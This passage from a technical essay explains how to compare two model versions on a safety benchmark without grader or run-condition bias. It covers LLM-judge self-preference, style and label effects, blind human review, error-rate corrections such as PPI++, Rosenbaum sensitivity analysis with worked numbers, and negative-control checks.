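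When failures are rare, though, a grader that misses more of its own failures than the other version's has only a small effect on the measured difference. For example, both versions might fail 5 percent of prompts, while the grader misses 20 percent of the old version's failures and 30 percent of the new version's. If the grader flags no safe responses, the measured failure rates are 4.0 and 3.5 percent.

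Not all graders favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025), which controlled for answer quality, found a positive self-bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in some weaker Claude models and a negative one in Llama 3 8B. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used three models as both judges and test subjects. The models' relative standing differed little between the full panel and each judge alone, compared with the variation between repeated runs. Because neither the size nor the direction of the bias is predictable, the developer has to measure it for the particular grader and versions.

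### Length, style and format

An update often changes how a model writes, and that alone can change the grades. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested safety graders on responses that a language model had rewritten in different styles. With a storytelling style, the share of harmful responses that went undetected rose by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench grader, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard, while LlamaGuard instead flagged more safe responses. The rewriting had almost no effect on human judgments. Bullet points made all the graders slightly more accurate.

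A change like this could hide a real decline in safety. Suppose failures rise from 2 to 5 percent, but the new version tells more stories and the grader's catch rate drops from 90 to 66 percent. With a 1 percent false-flag rate, the measured rates are 2.8 and 4.3 percent, an increase of about 1.5 points instead of 3.

A grader may also favor longer answers. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, answers twice as long tended to score 0.59 rubric points higher and rank 1.3 places better, even after accounting for which model wrote them. Longer answers may have been more complete, so this may not all be bias.

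A grader that is accurate on the old version's responses may be less accurate on the new version's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges validated on one model's outputs become less reliable on another's.

### Strict and loose scoring of the same answers

Even when the grader is a fixed program with no access to version labels, the conclusion about an update can depend on how the program handles formatting. Xu and Wu scored model responses to the instruction-following test IFBench in two ways. Strict scoring applied each check to the response as written, while loose scoring repeated the checks after standardizing some surface formatting.

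| Upgrade | Change under strict scoring (points) | Change under loose scoring (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.9 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −2.0 | about +0.7 |

The responses are the same in both columns. In the upgrade from GPT-5.5 to Sol, nearly all of the decline under strict scoring comes from formatting. Responses with a format failure rose from 771 to 1,352 out of 15,000, while those that were wrong for other reasons barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534.

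Neither score is wrong, because a misplaced symbol may break a program that reads the model's output but wouldn't matter to a person. But the developer has to decide, before seeing the results, which kind of failure matters. In a safety test, a grader might look for a refusal with fixed wording, or for a verdict on the last line. If the new version refuses just as often but in different words, strict scoring would count those refusals as failures.

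### People who know which version they are reading

Human graders can also be biased. Developers who have spent months on an update may read its responses more generously or look harder for problems in it. The best evidence on how knowing who got which treatment affects assessments comes from medical trials. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that, for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, odds ratios were 36 percent lower on average when assessors knew, which exaggerated the treatments' benefits. That figure comes from a single analysis with a wide confidence interval (4 to 57 percent). When researchers pooled objective and subjective outcomes, they found almost no effect.

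*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, also found signs of exaggerated benefits but rated the certainty of most of the evidence as low. Judging whether a response is unsafe is often subjective, so the figures for subjective outcomes are probably more relevant. Hiding the version labels takes little effort in any case.

### One frozen grader and a blind review

A developer can prevent most of these problems with a fixed procedure.

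1. Choose one grader and freeze it, including the exact model version, instructions, rubric and settings. If the grader has changed since the old version's responses were scored, score them again.
2. Avoid a grader that is one of the two versions or a closer relative of one than of the other. A panel of models from several families is better.
3. Remove version names, file names and anything else that identifies the source, and show the grader one response at a time.
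4. Mix the two versions' responses in random order.
5. Run the exact test on the resulting grades.
6. Have people review both responses to every discordant item, without seeing the version or the original grade. Mix in some items on which the two grades agreed, so that reviewers can't assume that one response in each pair is a failure.
7. Report the discordant split before and after the review.

With the first four steps in place, even a poor grader can't create a difference between two versions that write the same kinds of responses, because it can't tell them apart. If the versions write differently, the grader could still react to that, which the human review is meant to catch.

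The review is quick because the p-value depends only on the discordant items. The running example has 15 of them, so the reviewers read 30 of the 600 responses, plus the ones mixed in. At two minutes each, the 30 responses take an hour, compared with 20 hours for all 600. Suppose the reviewers decide that 7 of the 12 items counted against the new version were false flags, and they agree with the grader on everything else. The split becomes 5 to 3, and the p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.73.

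### Errors on items graded alike

Reviewing only the discordant items can bias the comparison, because reviewers never see failures the grader missed on items where it marked both versions safe. Suppose each version truly fails 9 of the 300 prompts, and no prompt makes both fail. The grader catches 90 percent of the old version's failures and 66 percent of the new one's, and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe responses. Reviewers who make no mistakes will still confirm about 8 failures by the old version and 6 by the new one. The new version looks safer only because the grader missed more of its failures.

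Medical researchers face this problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. Retesting only the patients on whom the two tests disagree is called discrepancy analysis, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an evaluation of a test for respiratory infections, uses a sensible compromise. A separate laboratory retested the samples on which the tests disagreed, without knowing the original results. The researchers reported the retest findings but did not change their main results to reflect them.

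Reviewers can check the items graded alike by reading a random sample of them. In the running example, 282 items were marked safe for both versions. If the reviewers read 60 of these, chosen at random, and find no missed failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at most 12 of the 282 contain one. That isn't very reassuring, since 12 missed failures by the old version would cancel out the 12 items that count against the new one. If they read 150 and find none, the limit drops to 3. The reviewers should also read the 3 items on which both versions were marked as failing, because one of those flags may be false.

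If the reviewers read 60 of 282 items, each missed failure they find represents about 4.7 among the 282. The developer can use these weights to estimate the true gap, but the exact test no longer applies, because the original grader influenced which items the reviewers saw. To keep the exact test's guarantee, people have to grade every item, or a random subset chosen without regard to the grades. A subset of 100 items would contain only about 5 discordant ones, too few for any result to be significant. For a benchmark of 300 prompts and an important decision, 20 hours of blind reading may be the best option.

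### Correcting the grades with a labelled subset

On larger benchmarks, the developer can have people label some of the responses and use those labels to correct the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's two error rates from responses that both people and the grader have marked. A formula from epidemiology then gives

true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

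In the earlier example, where both versions truly fail 3 percent of prompts, this works perfectly if the developer knows each version's error rates:

old: (0.0367 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.03

new: (0.0755 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.03

To reduce labelling, a developer might estimate the error rates from the old version's responses and apply them to both versions. The new version's corrected rate would be (0.0755 − 0.01)/0.89, or 7.4 percent. The correction would make the comparison worse, because the false gap would grow from 3.9 to 4.4 points.

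In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much worse case in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge model, Mistral Large, was bad at recognizing Gemma's wrong answers and scored Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates gave an estimate near zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The formula divides by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, so small errors become very large when the grader can barely tell good answers from bad ones.

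Another method, known as PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to make them more precise. Applied to the gap between two versions, it gives

corrected gap = human gap on labelled items + λ × (grader's gap on all items − grader's gap on labelled items).

Suppose the grader's scores show a gap of 3 points on all the items and 4 points on a random labelled subset, where the human labels show a gap of 2 points. With λ = 1, the corrected gap is 2 + (3 − 4), or 1 point. The method chooses λ to minimize the variance, so if the grader is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the biology example, PPI++ got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times the true lead.

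All these corrections assume that the human labels are right, and PPI++ also needs the labelled items to be representative of the rest. Using the same error rates for both versions further assumes that the grader treats them alike, which is what we are trying to establish. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the grader's error rates separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when those rates are poor or clearly differ between the models.

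Those rates are hard to estimate when failures are rare. With 100 safe responses from each version, the grader in the earlier example would wrongly flag, on average, one from the old version and five from the new. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.21 for that difference, so the developer could easily miss the bias that produced the entire gap. The catch rate is even harder to estimate, because 100 randomly chosen responses would include only about three true failures.

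*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that is affected by the same shortage. The test uses a small human-labelled set and a much larger machine-graded one to check whether one model's failure rate is below a fixed limit, and it sets a stricter cut-off to allow for uncertainty about the grader. One of the paper's illustrations uses 100 human labels and a limit of 25 percent, so a model at the limit would produce about 25 labelled failures. At a limit of 3 percent it would produce about three, which is hardly enough for the normal approximation behind the cut-off. A developer who can't afford enough labels can still calculate how large a grading bias would have to be to explain the result.

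## How much bias would it take to overturn the result?

The exact test assumes that if two versions don't truly differ, each discordant item is equally likely to count against either one. Biased item selection, running conditions or grading can make those odds uneven. Even without knowing how uneven they are, the developer can assume an upper limit on the odds, recompute the p-value for the worst case, and raise the limit until the result is no longer significant.

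Paul Rosenbaum developed this kind of sensitivity analysis in 1987 for observational studies, in which nobody assigns the treatments. Hasegawa and Small (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data*, describe his analysis of a study that paired heavy smokers with similar nonsmokers. A hidden trait that made people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer could explain the extra deaths among smokers only if it raised the odds of smoking about sixfold and predicted lung cancer almost perfectly.

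A prompt that both versions answer is also a matched pair, but here the labels "old" and "new" are fixed and the responses vary. *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Flexible Matched Designs* (Li, 2024) shows that Rosenbaum's calculation still works if the labels are kept fixed and the outcomes are treated as random.

### The worst-case p-value

The bias factor, γ (gamma), is the greatest odds that a discordant item counts against the new version when the versions don't truly differ. The probability of that is then at most γ/(1 + γ) on each item. Raising it on any item can only make a lopsided split more likely, so the worst case has every item at the limit. If *b* of *m* discordant items count against the new version, the worst-case one-sided p-value is

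p = Σ C(m, x) γ^x / (1 + γ)^m, summing over x = b, …, m.

At γ = 1, this value is the ordinary one-sided p-value. In the running example, where 12 of 15 discordant items go against the new version, it rises quickly as γ increases.

| Bias factor γ | Highest chance that an item counts against the new version | Expected number out of 15 | Worst-case one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.5 | 0.018 |
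| 1.2 | 54.5% | 8.2 | 0.039 |
| 1.3 | 56.5% | 8.5 | 0.054 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 9.0 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 10.0 | 0.21 |

The p-value reaches 0.05 at a γ of about 1.27. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) calls this γ the "sensitivity value". A bias that raised the chance from 50 to 56 percent would therefore be enough to overturn the result.

A two-sided test allows only 2.5 percent in each tail, so a smaller bias, with odds of about 1.08, would overturn the result. This is also the lower end of the exact confidence interval for the odds, which ran from 1.08 to 22, because a bias with any odds in that interval could explain the data without a real difference.

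The same method works for graded scores. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) gives the general form, in which each difference keeps its size and is positive with probability γ/(1 + γ). In the earlier example with six nonzero harm differences, the one-sided p-value rises from 0.047 to above 0.05 at a γ of only 1.03.

### From odds to items

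It is hard to judge whether 1.27 is a lot of bias, but we can convert it into items. Suppose that bias alone decides some of the discordant items, always against the new version, and the rest are fair coin tosses. The share that bias decides is then

(γ − 1) / (γ + 1).

At 1.27 this is 12 percent, or fewer than two of the 15 items.

Very small grading errors can have this effect. In the earlier grading example, with false-flag rates of 1 percent for the old version and 5 percent for the new, the odds that a discordant item counts against the new version are 4.3 to 1. If the new version's rate is 1.35 percent instead, the odds are still about 1.28 to 1, even though it gets only about one more false flag per 300 prompts than the old version.

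A more lopsided result can withstand much more bias. In *V³AST-Bench*, 227 combinations of task and harness counted against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7 against Opus 4.8, so the bias would have to work against the older model. If the combinations were independent, the crossing point would be about 17, and bias would have to determine the outcome of about 208 of the 234 discordant combinations.

But each task appears with up to four harnesses, so the combinations are not independent. In the least favourable arrangement, the 227 combinations come from 57 tasks and the 7 come from seven other tasks. If we count tasks instead of combinations, the crossing point is still about 4. Modest bias is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though *V³AST-Bench* calls the comparison descriptive and does not attribute the gap to training.

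A larger benchmark that split in the same proportion as the running example would raise the crossing point, but never above 4, the ratio of the two counts, because a bias of that size would produce the same split by itself. With ten times as many prompts and a split of 120 to 30, the crossing point would rise from 1.27 to about 2.8.

Wilson calls this kind of limit the "design sensitivity" and shows that it is lower when the null hypothesis concerns only the average effect. In the earlier example with 70 discordant pairs in one direction and 30 in the other, the crossing point at the one-sided 2.5 percent level is about 1.5 for the hypothesis of no effect on anyone. For the hypothesis of no average effect, it is 1.03, and no amount of data could raise it above 170/130, or 1.31. These figures, too, apply only loosely to models that sample their responses.

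### Independence and a limit on every item

The binomial formula, like the exact test, assumes that items are independent, so the p-value may be too small when the benchmark contains item families, even at γ = 1. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* finds that repeated evaluations often vary more than a binomial model predicts, especially with AI agents.

Independence can also fail when a bias affects a whole run. Suppose a fault in the service is equally likely to affect either version's run. If it affects the new version's, each discordant item has odds of 4 to 1 of counting against that version. If it affects the old version's, the odds are reversed. Before the run, every discordant item has even odds, so γ seems to be 1. But the chance that at least 12 of 15 discordant items count against the new version is 32 percent, not the 1.8 percent calculated for independent items with γ = 1. The developer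 has to choose γ for the conditions the run may have had, which here means 4.

Rosenbaum's bound also requires the odds to stay within γ on every discordant item. That is hard to defend if, for example, the grader always flags a phrase that only the new version uses, because the odds have no limit on items where that phrase appears.

Hasegawa and Small show that for pass-or-fail data, the bias only needs to be limited on average. If the probabilities of counting against the new version average no more than γ/(1 + γ) over the discordant items, the worst-case p-value is still valid, as long as the observed count is at least the count expected at that limit. Biases in opposite directions on different items can therefore cancel out. This result does not hold in general for graded scores.

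The example also shows how outside data can suggest a value for γ. A study of 699 drivers who had been in collisions compared their cellphone use just before the crash with their use at the same time on an earlier day. In the most cautious comparison, 135 drivers had used the phone only before the crash and 43 only on the earlier day. That result holds for γ up to 2.4.

However, some drivers may not have been driving at the earlier time, and in the 1990s many people used a cellphone only in the car. For them, a discordant result could go only one way. In a separate survey of people who had reported crashes, 65 percent had been driving at the same time the day before. Hasegawa and Small treated the other 35 percent as certain to count against phone use and the rest as fair:

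0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675.

This corresponds to a γ of about 2.1, so the result survives this particular bias.

### Related methods in AI research

No published comparison of two model versions appears to report a bias factor. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) applied Rosenbaum's bounds, but it compared matched students with and without AI-guided support rather than models. Some of its results withstood a γ of about 2.5.

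The closest method for model graders may be the one in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), which limits the average effect of irrelevant changes to the grader's input. The paper rejects worst-case analysis as "inherently too conservative" because a single change could move a score across the whole scale. That objection is weaker for a developer who can limit the average bias over pass-or-fail items.

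Another approach is to find the fewest data points whose removal would change the conclusion. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, a conference talk, reports that removing 0.003 percent of human preferences can change which language model ranks first. In the running example, removing one of the 12 items that count against the new version raises the two-sided p-value from 0.035 to 0.057.

### Running the old version against itself

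To check for bias in the running conditions, the developer can run the old version twice, once under its original conditions and once under the new version's. The model is the same in both runs, so a significant McNemar result suggests that the conditions or the grading caused the difference.

The two runs have to differ in whatever differed in the real comparison. Kaplan had 40 model configurations answer every question twice. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two rounds excluded zero for two configurations on questions about self-interest, one on questions about accepting oversight and none on harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about two for each type of question.

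But when Kaplan ran the unmodified model on different server instances, its results varied by up to about 3 points, as large as the gap in the running example. Some of these differences were significant at first, but not after Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, so they may have been noise. Still, repeated runs on one server could not have revealed a difference between servers.

### Items on which no difference is expected

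The developer can also add negative-control items, such as harmless questions that closely resemble the risky ones, where there is no reason to expect the two versions to differ in safety. If the grader marks more of the new version's answers to these items as unsafe, people can read those answers to see whether the grader or the model is at fault.

Control items must be subject to the same bias as the real ones. A grader that misgrades long refusals may still grade recipes correctly, so recipes would make a poor control for a benchmark that draws many refusals.

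In Kaplan's experiments, training a model on correct medical advice did not make its behaviour less aligned, but it moved an internal measure of power-seeking about twice as far as then adding harmful advice did. Without the correct-advice control, a developer could have mistaken an ordinary effect of training for a sign of harm.

### Identical answers under different labels

In a label-swap check, the grader scores the same response twice in separate conversations, once labelled as the old version's and once as the new version's. Any consistent gap between the two scores must come from the label.

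Labels can have large effects on graders' verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave graders two summaries written by the same language model, but labelled one as the work of a traditional program. With ordinary instructions, the labels shifted 29 to 51 percent of the probability towards the verdict they favoured, depending on the grader.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ingredients. All ten gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own than to sets labelled as another model's, regardless of who had chosen them. The average gap was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the researchers found no overall self-preference. That analysis adjusted for quality and for each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets. The effect of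 the labels is another reason to hide them.

Even a file name can affect current graders' scores. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the file name, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Averaged over the documents, most effects were 0.2 points or less, but some effects on individual documents were larger. Compared with labels naming rival models, the Claude label lowered Sonnet's score by 0.56 points on one document and raised it by 0.75 on another.

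If opposite effects like these also occur in pass-or-fail safety grading, they may largely cancel in the exact test. A check on a handful of responses could easily misjudge the average effect. The check should also present the text to the grader in the same way as the real grading. In a small follow-up with one document, the Claude label raised the score by 0.69 points when the text was part of the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28 when a Claude model opened the text as a file.

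A label swap cannot detect a grader that reacts to a version's style, because the two texts are identical. The developer needs human scores to detect this bias. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which tested models on olympiad mathematics, subtracted the human score from the model grader's score for each solution. It then shuffled the labels "OpenAI" and "not OpenAI" 10,000 times to measure how large a gap between the two groups' differences could arise by chance.

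### What a passed check is worth

Passing one of these checks on 300 items is weak evidence that there is no bias. Suppose the old version disagrees with itself on ten items, split five to five. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit for the odds is 3.5, far above the 1.27 that would overturn the running example. With ten discordant items, the one-sided test rejects only if at least nine fall on the same side. It would therefore miss even a bias factor of 4, enough to explain the whole 12–3 split, more than 60 percent of the time.

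The developer would need about 200 discordant results, split exactly evenly, to bring the upper limit down to 1.27. If the old version disagrees with itself on 3 percent of prompts, getting that many would require running all 300 prompts about 22 times under each set of conditions. Repeating the prompts is legitimate here because the question is about bias on these particular prompts, but the runs should be spread out over time so that a temporary problem doesn't affect them all.

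A very large check, by contrast, can find a statistically significant bias that is too small to matter. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that almost every test of its graders would count as showing a bias if significance were the only criterion, because a handful of changed verdicts is significant when a grader otherwise gives the same verdicts. It therefore also required the effect to exceed a margin. For a version comparison, the useful result is similarly an estimate of the odds with an upper limit, and the developer can use that limit as γ.

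Suppose repeated runs of the old version produce 210 discordant results, of which 115 count against the new conditions. The estimated odds are 115/95, or 1.21, and at that value the running example is still significant, with a worst-case p-value of 0.041. But the 95 percent upper limit on the odds is just over 1.5, where the p-value is about 0.10. This limit can fall below the true odds up to 5 percent of the time, so a developer can keep the overall error rate to 5 percent by using a 97.5 percent limit and testing at the 2.5 percent level.

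This γ covers only bias from the conditions under which the models were run. If a label-swap check suggests a further factor of 1.2 and the two biases multiply the odds, the best estimate of the combined bias rises to about 1.45, which is more than the result in our example can withstand. Neither check would detect bias in how the developer chose the prompts.
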